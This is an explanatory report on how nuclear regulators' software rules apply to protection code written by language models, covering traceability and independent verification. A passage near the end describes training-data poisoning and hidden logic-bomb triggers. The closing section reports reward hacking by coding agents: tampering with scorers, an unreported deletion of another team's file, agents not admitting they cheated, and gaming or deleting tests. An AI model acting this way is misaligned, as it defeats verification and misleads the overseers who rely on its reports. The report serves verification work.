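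The organisation has to define the level of competence each task requires and show that its staff reach and maintain it. For a model, a developer might offer test results instead of training records. If the model were tested on a thousand protection functions with known answers and got 990 right, few human programmers could show as much direct evidence of their skill. But a competent engineer also notices that R1 to R6 leave open what a recovering channel does, and takes the question to the safety analysts. The developer could test for this by giving the model the six requirements many times and counting how often its replies mention the gap. Good results would be useful, but they would resemble the validation of a tool more than the qualification of staff, and a new version of the model would need new tests.

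Safety culture is harder to apply to an AI model. The task force is concerned that people who are unaware of the plant's dangers may give way to deadlines or stop paying attention to detail, so it calls for a written policy and a commitment from managers and staff at every level. A developer can tell the model in the prompt that the code will protect a reactor, which might improve the output, but that instruction is just another tool parameter. A regulator looks for safety culture in how people behave over years, for instance in whether they report their own mistakes.

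The source code listing for a safety system, or other explicit documentation, must name its authors, reviewers and approvers. If a model wrote the code, the developer could enter the model's name and version as the author. That would be honest and would help with tracing faults later, but it would not give the regulator anyone to question or the licensee anyone to hold to account. The obvious solution is for an engineer to sign instead.

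This view has some merit, because engineers already answer for things they did not make by hand, including machine code they have never read. The licensee also remains responsible for the safety of its plant whether a person or a model writes the program. But an engineer who signs for machine code relies on a qualified compiler, while one who signs for a model's code relies on their own reading of it and any checks that follow.

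Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by a British safety consultancy, warns that organisations often add a person to an AI system as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they may have had no reasonable chance of finding. The warning is about people who supervise AI in operation, but a reviewer with 5,000 lines of plausible code and a deadline is in much the same position. Better models may make this worse, because it is hard to stay alert for rare faults.

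Signing therefore makes an engineer responsible for the code, but the engineer's competence counts only if the engineer has applied it to this code. A regulator could test this by picking a line and asking the engineer to explain it without referring to the model. It could ask why the signal clears below 105% and not at 105%, or what happens if a fault flag and a high reading arrive in the same cycle. If the engineer had settled such questions in writing beforehand and could have written the code unaided, it would be fair to call the engineer the author and the model a tool, little more than a very capable text editor.

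An engineer who adopts the code as its author can't also be its independent verifier, so this solution requires a second qualified person. The model may write the code in minutes, but both people have to read it at human speed, so the developer saves less time than it hoped. The task force expects evidence that a project has enough staff for the work. It also wants a part of the licensee independent of the project team to watch for cost and schedule pressure, which with AI-generated code would fall mainly on the reviewers.

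### Code from an outside supplier

Under the task force's rules for pre-existing software, licensees already use code written by people they have never met, such as a ready-made operating system. A developer might argue that these rules also cover AI-generated code, because an AI company trained the model without the project's involvement.

This argument is wrong because the AI company made only the model in advance. The flux trip code did not exist until someone on the project wrote the prompt, ran the model and decided which output to keep. Those steps are part of the project's own development process, and the route excludes software still under development. The route exists only because nobody can redo the development of a finished product, whereas a project that has yet to generate its code can still develop it properly.

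The code would also lack operating history, the main evidence that this route depends on. Confidence in pre-existing software usually comes from its use in many applications, with records good enough to assess. The records must cover the same version, or parts that later releases left unchanged, under the same pattern of use. A newly generated trip function has no operating hours. The model may have written millions of other programs that work well, but their records would not meet this requirement for the new function.

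AI-generated code may reach nuclear plants inside products that manufacturers sell to many industries. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code from language models. The most likely products are probably smart sensors and actuators, which have a small processor and built-in software. The task force already has a similar problem with these instruments, because a manufacturer may replace a conventional instrument with a smart one without the buyer noticing. It therefore requires licensees to set up their purchasing so that they recognise the change. Licensees must also compare the manufacturer's production process with a safety standard and make up for any gaps with other evidence, such as extra tests.

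Those rules do not specifically require a manufacturer to declare that a model wrote its code. A licensee that examined the production process carefully would probably find out. But where the plant can tolerate more than one failure in a hundred demands, the task force recognises that the licensee may not need access to the source code. A licensee that wanted to be sure would have to ask in the purchase contract whether a model wrote the code.

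The AI company might count as a supplier to the project. Only companies with demonstrable competence in developing systems may contribute to any stage of development. Taken literally, this rule would require the AI company to show a safety policy and staff records, like any other subcontractor. It seems more natural to treat the company as a tool vendor, as developers do with compiler makers, but then the duties in chapter 1.5 still apply, including access to the company's quality records.

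The task force's security rules apply however the model is classified, because they cover software tools and everything in the supply chain that can affect the safety system. A developer that sent reactor design documents to a model on another company's computers would have to guard against disclosure. The developer would also have to check the model's output for unused code and unspecified functions, since both can hide a deliberate weakness.

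### What regulators have said about AI

Most of what regulators have published on AI, including the task force's brief mention of it, concerns AI that runs in the plant.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the NRC, is the closest thing to a joint statement on AI-generated code. The three regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. One of their four groups covers uses where a failure would be serious but there is enough time to verify the output before anyone uses it. AI that helps to design safety systems may belong there. Because an undetected error could significantly affect safety, the regulators call for a robust verification process for any output. A model that writes a trip function fits this description well, although the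 paper does not mention code.

The paper also says that the tool requirements of IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880 may well apply to AI, or at least serve as a starting point. The relevant questions are whether a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether its output can be verified by other means. A model that writes the flux trip can introduce a fault. Whether it can miss one matters only if the developer also uses it to test or review code. Whether its output can be verified depends on the specification and the checks, as it did under the common position. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and most of its other concerns, such as performance that degrades as plant data change, do not apply to fixed source code.

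A study by Adelard describes the use of generative AI to write and test software as a "particular concern" for computer-based systems, but does not propose a method for assessing such software. Its main argument is about AI components, whose behaviour comes from training data and which usually have no complete specification. Adelard points out that if engineers could specify the right behaviour for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. Engineers can specify a reactor trip in this way, so this objection to AI in the plant does not apply to a model that only writes the code.

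In the United States, the NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to review its rules. The institute, which reported in October 2024, examined more than 500 regulatory guides. It assessed whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave adequate help in evaluating AI. It found potential gaps in 71 guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute judged the guides on safety software adequate for both AI and other software, but thought they might need a supplement.

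This finding gives a developer of AI-generated code only limited help. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports how NRC staff took up the institute's advice. The institute had suggested a general guide on "software development with AI systems", which could include code written by a model. But the specific topics it proposed mainly concern software that contains AI: data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. A developer can reasonably conclude that the existing software guides apply to AI-generated code, but not that the NRC has considered the case and approved it.

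The NRC is unlikely to settle this question soon with a dedicated regulation. Its working group compared nine ways to provide guidance and ranked new rulemaking among the least desirable, along with revising the guides one by one, relying on industry AI standards and making no changes. It preferred lighter documents, such as interim staff guidance, or a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It recommended starting with areas where AI will affect regulated activities, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity.

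Later work has kept to similar subjects. In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework as generally sufficient for AI. Its joint project with France and Germany is about how regulators can use and evaluate natural language processing in nuclear oversight. NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project in which regulators and industry experts examined AI for real-time plant monitoring.

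A working group preparing an amendment to the European railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, plans to clarify that the table in which AI appears is mainly about the design of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. Nuclear developers have no equivalent text to cite.

Dennis says that without guidance, applicants and evaluators both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. He advises applicants to meet the regulator before applying and to share draft reports early. For AI-generated code, those drafts would have to cover at least who counts as the author, which records the AI company will share, and which checks would support the application if the company shares none.

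## Tracing code to requirements

The developer has to show which code satisfies which requirement, whether a regulator treats a language model as a tool or as an author. Engineers do this with traceability links, which connect each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and connect all the code back to a requirement. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires this traceability for safety code, and also requires the developer to be able to trace every verification result to the corresponding requirements.

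Forward links, from requirements to code, reveal missing functions, because a requirement with no linked code has probably not been implemented. Backward links, from code to requirements, reveal code that no requirement calls for. The task force wants a design that covers every requirement and contains nothing unnecessary, so a developer needs links in both directions.

Framatome's verifier makes both comparisons automatically when the requirements are a function block diagram. When the requirements are in English, a person or a model has to judge whether a piece of code satisfies a given requirement.

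### A trace table for the flux trip

Suppose a model writes the flux trip as four C functions, and an engineer fills in this table.

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Signal turns on at 110% | `update_channel`, comparison with 110 | Readings just below, at and above 110% |
| R2. Signal clears below 105% | `update_channel`, comparison with 105 | Falling readings around 105% |
| R3. Two valid signals trip the reactor | `vote`, count of at least two | All combinations of four signals |
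| R4a. After one fault, two of three | `vote`, skips faulty channels | Each channel faulty in turn |
| R4b. After two faults, one of two | None | None |
| R5. Three or more faults trip the reactor | `vote`, fault count of at least three | Every set of three or four faults |
| R6. Trip stays latched until reset | `latch` | Trip, fall in flux, reset |
| None | `startup_delay`, blocks trips for two seconds after power-up | None |

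The empty row for R4b reveals a serious defect. The program skips faulty channels but still requires two signals to trip. If channels 3 and 4 are faulty and the other two read 115% and 108%, R4 requires a trip, but the program does nothing. From a fresh start, it gives the wrong answer for 24 of the 256 combinations of reading bands and faults. Tests with no more than one faulty channel at a time would not reveal the defect.

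The gap is visible only because the table splits R4 in two. With a single row for R4, the engineer could have entered "skips faulty channels", and the row would have looked complete. More detailed links reveal more gaps but take more work to keep up to date.

The last row has code but no requirement. The model may have added the delay because many industrial programs ignore sensor readings until the power supplies settle. The delay might be a good idea here, but someone has to decide that. The task force accepts that designers sometimes see the need for an "added feature" during production, and wants such features to appear in the requirements and the validation tests. The engineer should either delete the delay or propose it to the safety analysts as a new requirement.

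### An early experiment with a shutdown algorithm

Language models have made almost the same mistake in voting logic. In *An Empirical Study of the Code Generation of Safety-Critical Software Using LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a nuclear shutdown algorithm much like the flux trip. The algorithm has threshold comparators with hysteresis, a two-of-four voter that accounts for "quality bits" (fault flags), and a flip-flop that stores the result.

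The study tried three prompts. One gave the overall requirements, another gave specific requirements, and an augmented prompt combined the functional requirements with general features of the domain and constraints such as coding standards.

| | Overall requirements | Specific requirements | Augmented prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 63 | 116 | 144 |
| Functional completeness | 30% | 80% | 100% |
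| Functional correctness | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Static analysis | 16 style warnings | 4 errors, 15 style warnings | 5 style warnings |
| Main functional faults | No threshold comparator; flip-flop and fault handling in the voter incomplete | No hysteresis; fault handling in the voter incomplete | None reported |

A forward trace would have found every functional fault in the table. The voter's fault handling was still incomplete with the more specific prompt, so it seems easy for a model to implement requirements like R4 only partly.

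Liu and colleagues also compared the AI model with SCADE, the graphical tool that MTU used for its diesel controller. Development took one hour with the AI model and 24 hours with SCADE. But according to their comparison, the AI model's code needs comprehensive verification, while a correct SCADE model implies correct code. For a safety system, that verification could easily use up the 23 hours saved.

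The 100% result is weak evidence about nuclear software in general. It comes from one nuclear algorithm, and the researchers wrote the tests themselves. Experts had also refined the requirements before the augmented prompt, so the improvement may be due as much to their work as to the model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study is mainly of historical interest.

### Newer results on control code

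The task force requires written coding rules before coding starts, and a programming language restricted to a safe subset. For C and C++, many industries use the rules of the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA). Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for checksum code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++.

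None of the models wrote code free of rule violations. A static analysis tool found between 13 and 67 violations in programs of 52 to 69 lines, and the program with the fewest did not compile. The counts overstate the problem, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. Every model could correct an individual violation when told to. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now well out of date, and the task was small. Rule violations are among the easiest faults to deal with, because the tool lists them in seconds and the developer can send the list back to the model.

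Wrong behaviour is harder to detect. *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (2025) addresses this with mathematical checks of what the code does. It reports 540 correct programs out of 800 for one vehicle module, but only 59 and 46 out of 800 for two others. A low success rate matters less here because the developer needs only one correct program, provided the verification reliably rejects the rest.

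Some of the programs broke data-handling rules, for instance by reading or writing a signal more than once. In the flux trip, a program that read the flux twice in one cycle could compare one value with 110% and a different value with 105%. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the most frequent faults that six models made in four safety-related driving tasks, to help reviewers look for them.

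A much broader test exists for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects AI-generated programs to a simulated plant whose sensors respond to the program's commands. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands come in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

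The benchmark has 100 tasks, which give 473 cases when run under different conditions. Pooling the results for its two groups of tasks gives these success rates:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% |

Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks several functions of one job, and hard tasks independent jobs that share equipment. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and newer ones than those tested are already in use. But on the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of the motion-control cases and 32% of the material-handling cases that ran.

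Each model had a single attempt at each program, without tools or feedback. A real project would let the model test and revise its work, but four published workflows that add such steps did not consistently improve GPT-5.5's results. Of the cases whose GPT-5.5 programs passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs, 37% still ended in failure or a safety violation.

The flux trip has about ten inputs and outputs, roughly as many as an easy task in the benchmark, so the results on easy tasks are probably the better guide to it. A whole protection system, in which trips, bypasses and test modes interact, might be closer to the medium or hard tasks. The comparison is loose because the benchmark uses factory tasks and Kim and colleagues have not validated the simulated plant against real equipment. Even with a 97% success rate, a developer would have to look for the 3% that fail.

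### Trace links written by the model

A model can also fill in the trace table, or mark each function with the requirement it satisfies, but each link is only a claim until someone has checked it. Suppose the model links R4b to `vote`. An engineer can read the function, run a test with two faulty channels, then deliberately break the relevant line and confirm that the test now fails. If the link passes these checks, it counts as evidence whether a model or a person proposed it.

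*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) measures how often a model's links between requirements and code are right. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time with all the source files, and compared its answers with known links in three software systems. Recall is the share of the true links that the model found, and precision is the share of its proposed links that were true.

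| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, cautious prompt | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| One pass, prompt that favours completeness | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Debate, prompt that favours completeness | 71.0% | 24.5% |

In the debate, one copy of the model argued for links, another argued against them, and a third decided. Banerjee and colleagues prioritized recall because people might never discover a link that the model missed. For a forward trace in a safety demonstration, a false link is arguably worse, because a false link in the row for R4b would hide the missing vote, while a missing link leaves a gap in the table that someone will investigate.

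With the prompt that favours completeness, more than four out of five proposed links were false, so people would have to check them all. The proposed links covered an average of 12.8% of all possible requirement-file pairs. At that rate, a system with 500 requirements and 300 source files would have about 19,000 links to check. The flux trip has only four functions, so an engineer could trace it by hand.

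These figures are for links that the model had to reconstruct in existing Java code. A model that recorded its links while writing a program might do better, though Banerjee and colleagues note that AI-generated code usually comes without explicit links. They also cite earlier work in which coding agents did not always describe their own changes accurately. Their single-pass method worked best on well-documented code with consistent names. The task force already recommends names that have a meaning in the plant, such as "set point" and "trip", which should help both people and models.

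An earlier comparison, *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), found the opposite balance. Precision was high, but the models found only 47% to 75% of the true links. They also produced "phantom links" to code that was not in the supplied files. A simple script can catch these by checking that each link's target exists.

*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all methods for recovering links work retrospectively, and proposes making traceability part of the code's structure instead. For the flux trip, the build process could reject any function that lacks a requirement number. Every function would then have a number, but an engineer would still have to check that it was the right one.

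### Reasons that nobody recorded

An engineer can check a link between a requirement and code by examining both, but may have nothing to compare with a model's reason for a design choice.

Suppose the program clears a channel's signal when the channel recovers from a fault. R1 to R6 do not cover this case, so the backward trace from this code does not lead to a requirement. If the engineer asks the model for a reason, the response might be that the old signal could be out of date. That reason may be sound engineering but unrelated to how the model produced the code. Another run might have produced code that keeps the old signal, with an equally fluent justification.

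The developer can therefore use the model's answer as a suggestion, but shouldn't present it as a record of the design. An engineer checks the suggestion against the safety analysis. If the analysis supports it, the engineer adds the rule to the requirements, with a reason that people take responsibility for, so that the code has a requirement to trace to.

The task force also says that comments in code must give an independent reviewer enough information to check the code against its specification. When a tool generates the code, the same rules apply to the tool's inputs. If a regulator treats the model as a tool, the explanations belong in the specification and the prompt, and comments that the model adds to its output do not replace them.

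### Functions nobody asked for

The start-up delay is easy to find because it is a separate function. An unrequested feature is more dangerous inside a function that is properly linked to a requirement. The task force calls for defensive programming, in which code checks that values are within their expected range. A model might follow that advice by making `update_channel` reject any reading above 120% as implausible and keep the last good value.

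This does no harm if the rise is slow, because the signal turns on at 110%. In a very fast rise, all four channels might jump from 100% to 125% between two cycles. The program would then reject all four readings, keep the old value of 100% and not trip the reactor. A trace that links whole functions to requirements would miss this, because `update_channel` is linked to R1 and R2. The engineer has to trace every condition in the code to find that 120% isn't in any requirement.

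An attacker could also plant a function. Language models learn from public code, so someone who published enough doctored examples might teach a model to insert a weakness whenever a prompt mentions reactor protection. Someone who broke into the service that runs the model could change the code on its way to the developer. Running a downloaded model on the developer's own computers would prevent an attack on the service but not one on the training data.

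Planted code might do nothing until the four readings match one particular pattern. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it, as they would a forgotten debugging branch. The trigger might be a comparison with numbers that appear in no requirement, and a careful backward trace would find it. An attacker would try to disguise the trigger, but the task force's coding rules leave fewer ways to do so. For example, programmers must not use branches to computed addresses and should avoid tricks that make code harder to understand.

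Security researchers call such dormant code a logic bomb. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) proposes using formal verification to find logic bombs in industrial control programs and identify their triggers.

In the United States, NRC's *Criteria for Use of Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), a revision of Regulatory Guide 1.152, defines a secure development environment. In such an environment, physical, logical and programmatic controls keep "unwanted, unneeded and undocumented functionality", such as superfluous code and backdoors, out of the system from the first concept to testing. The definition concerns what ends up in the program, regardless of who put it there, so it would cover the start-up delay, the 120% filter and a planted trigger.

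The NRC issued the next revision in July 2023. The February draft, NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), replaces the agency's own text on secure development with the criteria in the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2. Under the draft, applicants are to assess the vulnerabilities of their development and operating environments and address any they find. The draft does not cover malicious attacks, which fall under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, and its accompanying guide.

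A language model falls on both sides of that division. It can add unneeded code by accident, which the vulnerability assessment covers, and an attacker can use it to compromise the software, which cyber security covers. A developer would be wise to address the model in both.

The backward trace also has to reach the machine code, because a compiler can add code too. The task force recommends back-translating the machine code as a precaution.

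### Wrong requirements

Even a perfect trace cannot show that the requirements are right, and AREVA named faulty requirements as a dominant cause of failure in application software. If someone types 110 into R1 where the safety analysts calculated 108, the code and the tests will match R1 and every link in the table will be correct.

The developer can extend the trace upwards, from R1 to the plant's safety analysis. The task force requires a demonstration that the software requirements satisfy those of the whole system and take account of its hazard analyses. This would probably catch the typing error, but it would not catch a mistake in the analysts' own calculation.

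A reader can also misunderstand a correct requirement. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, one AI workflow wrote both a control program and the properties for checking it. The program had to place a workpiece on a receiver. Both the code and the properties required the receiver to confirm receipt before the workpiece was released, but the receiver in the simulated plant could confirm only after the release. The program therefore passed its own checks but waited forever for the confirmation in the simulation.

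A similar mistake is possible in the flux trip, because R1 gives the limit in per cent and the sensors send 12-bit numbers. Suppose the highest number stands for 150% of full power, but the model writes the program as if it stood for 125%. The program would then trip the reactor at 132%. If the model also wrote the tests with the same scale, they would all pass, and the trace would be complete. The task force warns that assumptions about connected devices may be wrong, and that a simulation of the devices would then be inadequate too. It says the software requirements must define the interface with the instruments.

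Models may help engineers find weak requirements before anyone relies on them. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Volvo Cars in which a model turns the description of a driving function into Python code and runs it in simulated traffic. The system's main purpose is to help engineers find contradictions and ambiguities in the description by looking at the code and the simulation.

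A nuclear developer could try the same with R1 to R6 by having a model write 20 throwaway programs and running them through unusual sequences of faults and resets. If some programs kept a recovering channel's old signal and others cleared it, the developer would need to add a sentence to the requirements. The method would miss any gap that all 20 programs filled the same way. It would also miss the wrong limit in R1, because every program would trip at 110%.

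## Independent verification of AI-generated code

A language model that misinterprets the scale of a flux sensor can write a faulty program and then write tests that the program passes. Human programmers who check their own work can do the same, because the same misunderstanding can affect both their code and their tests. Nuclear rules therefore require someone other than the programmer to verify safety software. A developer that uses a language model has to decide who or what can do that verification.

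### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012-2004, a verification standard, divides independence into three parts in an annex (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in the development. They form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution, and use their own test and analysis tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the verification. It chooses what to examine, by which methods and when, and can report its findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers do not control the verification budget, so they cannot use it to cover their own delays.

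A verifier can lack any one of the three kinds of independence while having the other two. A verifier at another company who also reads R3 as meaning exactly two signals has managerial and financial independence, but will not find the fault. A verifier who reads R3 correctly may still not report the fault if the project manager decides on promotions, or may run out of money before checking the voting function.

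IEEE describes five ways to organise independent verification. In the strictest, called classical, one organisation develops the software, another verifies it, and all three kinds of independence are rigorous. Regulations generally require this form where an error could kill people. In the loosest, called embedded, members of the developer's organisation work beside the programmers and mainly check whether the programmers follow procedures. These checkers still should not be directly involved in development.

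Verifiers may share some tools with the developers, such as a compiler or a plant simulator that would cost too much to duplicate. Unless a shared tool has a long history of use, the verifiers have to test it for flaws that could hide errors in the software. A language model released a few months ago has no such history, so they would have to test it.

### How the NRC applies the standard

The 1986 edition of IEEE 1012 did not require independent verification, but the NRC added that requirement when it endorsed the edition in the original Regulatory Guide 1.168, *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (1997). Appendix B to 10 CFR 50 already required that people other than the designers check a design. Under the guide, the person accountable for verification must be independent of the person accountable for the design, and the verifiers must be competent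 in software engineering. The design schedule must not constrain their checks. Revision 2 of the guide, issued in 2013, endorses the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 with clarifications and exceptions.

According to NRC's draft *Guidance for Evaluation of the Application of IEEE Std 7-4.3.2* (2015), written for the agency's reviewers, NRC staff cannot review every requirement and every line of code, so they rely on the developer's verification and mostly assess the verifiers. The draft advises reviewers to interview the verification team and observe its relationship with the designers, because an organisation chart can show independence while the team is under pressure to hurry. Reviewers may also follow a few functions through development from start to finish. If one contains an error that the verifiers missed, they may well have missed others.

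Two of the draft's criteria do not work when a model writes the code. Under the draft, thorough verification should take as much effort as design, and verifiers should be at least as experienced and qualified as the designers. If a model writes the flux trip in a minute, equal effort would mean one minute of verification. The GPT-4 experiment with a shutdown algorithm suggested that quickly generated code needs more checking. A sensible developer would base the verification effort on how long a competent team would take to design the function by hand, and would choose verifiers who could have designed it themselves.

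Under the draft's rule on tools, a tool must meet the quality-assurance requirements of Appendix B unless the developer can prove that verification will catch the defects the tool introduces or misses. AI companies do not train general-purpose models under nuclear quality programmes, so a developer who wants to use one has to provide that proof.

### Assessment from outside the project

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software asks for two layers of checking. Chapter 2.5 of its common position (ONR's published copy) covers one of them, verification within the project. At the end of each phase, people independent of the team that designs and produces the software check that phase's output against its input. They record in writing any exchange with the designers that could significantly affect the results.

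Chapter 1.10 adds an independent assessment, similar in purpose to the UK's second leg. Assessors review the system and its safety demonstration. They must be competent, organisationally independent of the suppliers, and uninvolved in development, procurement or production. They propose how deep the assessment should go, and they examine the software and the people, tools and documents behind it. The task force updated this chapter in 2026, so a project should check the current wording.

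Both chapters assign the work to people, so a model can help a verifier or an assessor but cannot replace one, however good its results are.

The assessors have to examine the final version of the software. If the developer asks a model to tidy one function after the assessment and the model rewrites three, the assessors have to look at all three again.

Where practicable, assessors use different tools and techniques from the developer's. If they need to use the same ones, they must say so in the assessment plan and propose another way to keep both sides from missing the same fault. An assessor who wanted to use the model that wrote the code would have to explain how else they would find faults the model misses.

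The task force also recommends that verifiers report only anomalies and not suggest design changes. This is easy to violate by accident, because AI reviewers often return a corrected function along with the criticism. If the developer pastes the correction into the program, the reviewing model becomes one of the program's authors, and somebody else has to check that function.

For systems below the highest class, which would not include the flux trip, the task force lists the independence of the verification team among the requirements that a developer may be able to relax with a justification.

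### Four ways to check a model's code

| Arrangement | Technical independence | Managerial and financial independence |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes and checks | Fails | Fail |
| Two instances of one model | Mostly fails | Hold if a separate organisation runs and pays for the second |
| Models from two companies | Partly holds | Hold on the same condition |
| A model writes, people and conventional tools check | Holds if the checkers start from the requirements | Hold if the checkers have their own management and budget |

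Suppose a model writes a voting function that trips on exactly two signals, and the developer asks in the same conversation whether the code is correct. The model generates its answer from text that already includes its interpretation of R3. The developer also controls the questions, schedule and budget. This check is even less independent than embedded verification, where the checkers did not write the code.

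A second instance of the model, in a new conversation, starts without that text and may catch a chance error, such as a limit of 101 instead of 110. A separate company could run it, choose which functions to examine and pay for the work, which would satisfy the managerial and financial conditions. But both instances have the same numerical weights, so they are likely to interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way. Repeating the review does not solve this problem, because repetition only helps with faults that the model sometimes detects. If it detects a fault in half of its reviews, the chance that 20 reviews all miss it is about one in a million.

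Adding copies of the same model can make results worse. In traceability tests by Banerjee and colleagues, a debate between copies of GPT-5 missed more true links than a single pass with the same kind of prompt. The debate also removed many false links, but losing true findings is rarely acceptable when a verifier is looking for missing functions or hidden faults.

Models from two companies have different weights and partly different training, but how much this helps verification depends on how often they make the same mistakes. IEEE defines financial independence by who controls the verification budget, so verification is not financially independent if the developer pays for both models, even if the companies that make them compete. If an engineer mistakenly believes that the highest sensor reading stands for 125% of full power and writes that into both prompts, both models will use the wrong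 scale. The verifiers therefore have to write their own prompt from the system requirements.

An AI reviewer is also a weak check if a developer generates many programs and keeps those that pass. Suppose that only 46 of 800 programs are correct, as for one module in the automotive experiment, and that the reviewer passes all of these and one in twenty of the wrong ones. It accepts 46 good programs and about 38 bad ones. If the writing model got 97% of its programs right, only about one in 650 of the programs accepted by the same reviewer would be bad. The developer therefore needs to know both the writing model's error rate and the reviewer's to estimate how many accepted programs are wrong.

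All three kinds of independence are possible when people and conventional tools check the code. A static analyser or test rig does not rely on the model's interpretation of English, and the people can work for a separate organisation. Independence is lost if the checkers wrote the prompt or chose which output to keep, since that makes them developers. It is also weakened if they start by asking the model to explain its code, because they may then adopt its interpretation of the problem instead of forming their own.

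### Tests that copy the code's mistake

Every test needs an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether the output is correct. With AI-written tests, the oracle is often the weak point.

Four healthy channels, each with its signal on or off, give 16 combinations. From a fresh start, the reactor should trip in 11 of them. A program that trips only when exactly two signals are on would trip in six. If a model writes a test for each combination and takes the expected results from this program's code, all 16 tests pass with full line coverage. Five would fail if the expected results came from a correct reading of R3.

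Mutation testing does not expose the problem either. In this method, a tool makes small changes to the program and counts how many of them the tests detect. If the tool changed "exactly two" to "at least two", it would repair the program, but the tests would fail and the tool would count the change as detected.

Under the task force's rule, the project must document the expected test results and the method for deriving them, and should make both available before the tests run. A project that copied its expected results from the program's output would have to record that as its method. The verifiers must also compare calculations with values worked out in advance, which an engineer can do by hand in a few minutes for the 16 voting results.

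A developer can reduce copying by giving the test-writing model the requirements but not the code. However, a misreading of the requirements can still affect both the code and the tests, as it did with the workpiece receiver in Kim and colleagues' simulated factory.

Larger functions have too many cases to work out by hand. Verifiers could write a second program and compare its outputs with the first program's over many scenarios, a technique that IEEE suggests for reused software and considers useful for small functions. IEEE warns that an error in the second program can mask a similar error in the first. It expects this to be rare when the two programs come from independent sources, but that expectation has little basis if one model wrote both.

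### Agents that game their tests

Developers increasingly use models as agents that write code, run the tests and revise the code until the tests pass. Sometimes an agent gets a passing result without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives reward-hacking rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using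 and did not report the deletion.

In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest success rate on Kim and colleagues' easy control tasks, where it had no tools and therefore little opportunity to cheat. A developer that chose a coding agent by those results alone would have picked the one that cheated most often in Gray Swan's tests.

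The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in tests that required models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems. Each task had clear rules and a defined path to the solution. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit it when asked. A developer therefore cannot rely on an agent to say whether it followed the rules.

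The problem extends beyond security tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searched records of earlier agent runs, including runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In one form of cheating, the agent solved a task with information it would not have had in the real setting. People confirmed each case NIST counted, but the search may have missed others.

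None of these tests involved protection software, so a project cannot apply the rates directly to its own code. But an agent could easily cheat on the flux trip's tests. The 16,384 partition cases need only one reading from each band. If the tests always use 100, 107 and 115%, a program that treats only the exact value 115 as high will pass every case but fail to treat 116% as high. An agent that can see the expected results might write such a program after failing a few times to implement the real logic. An agent that can edit the test files might delete the failing tests instead.

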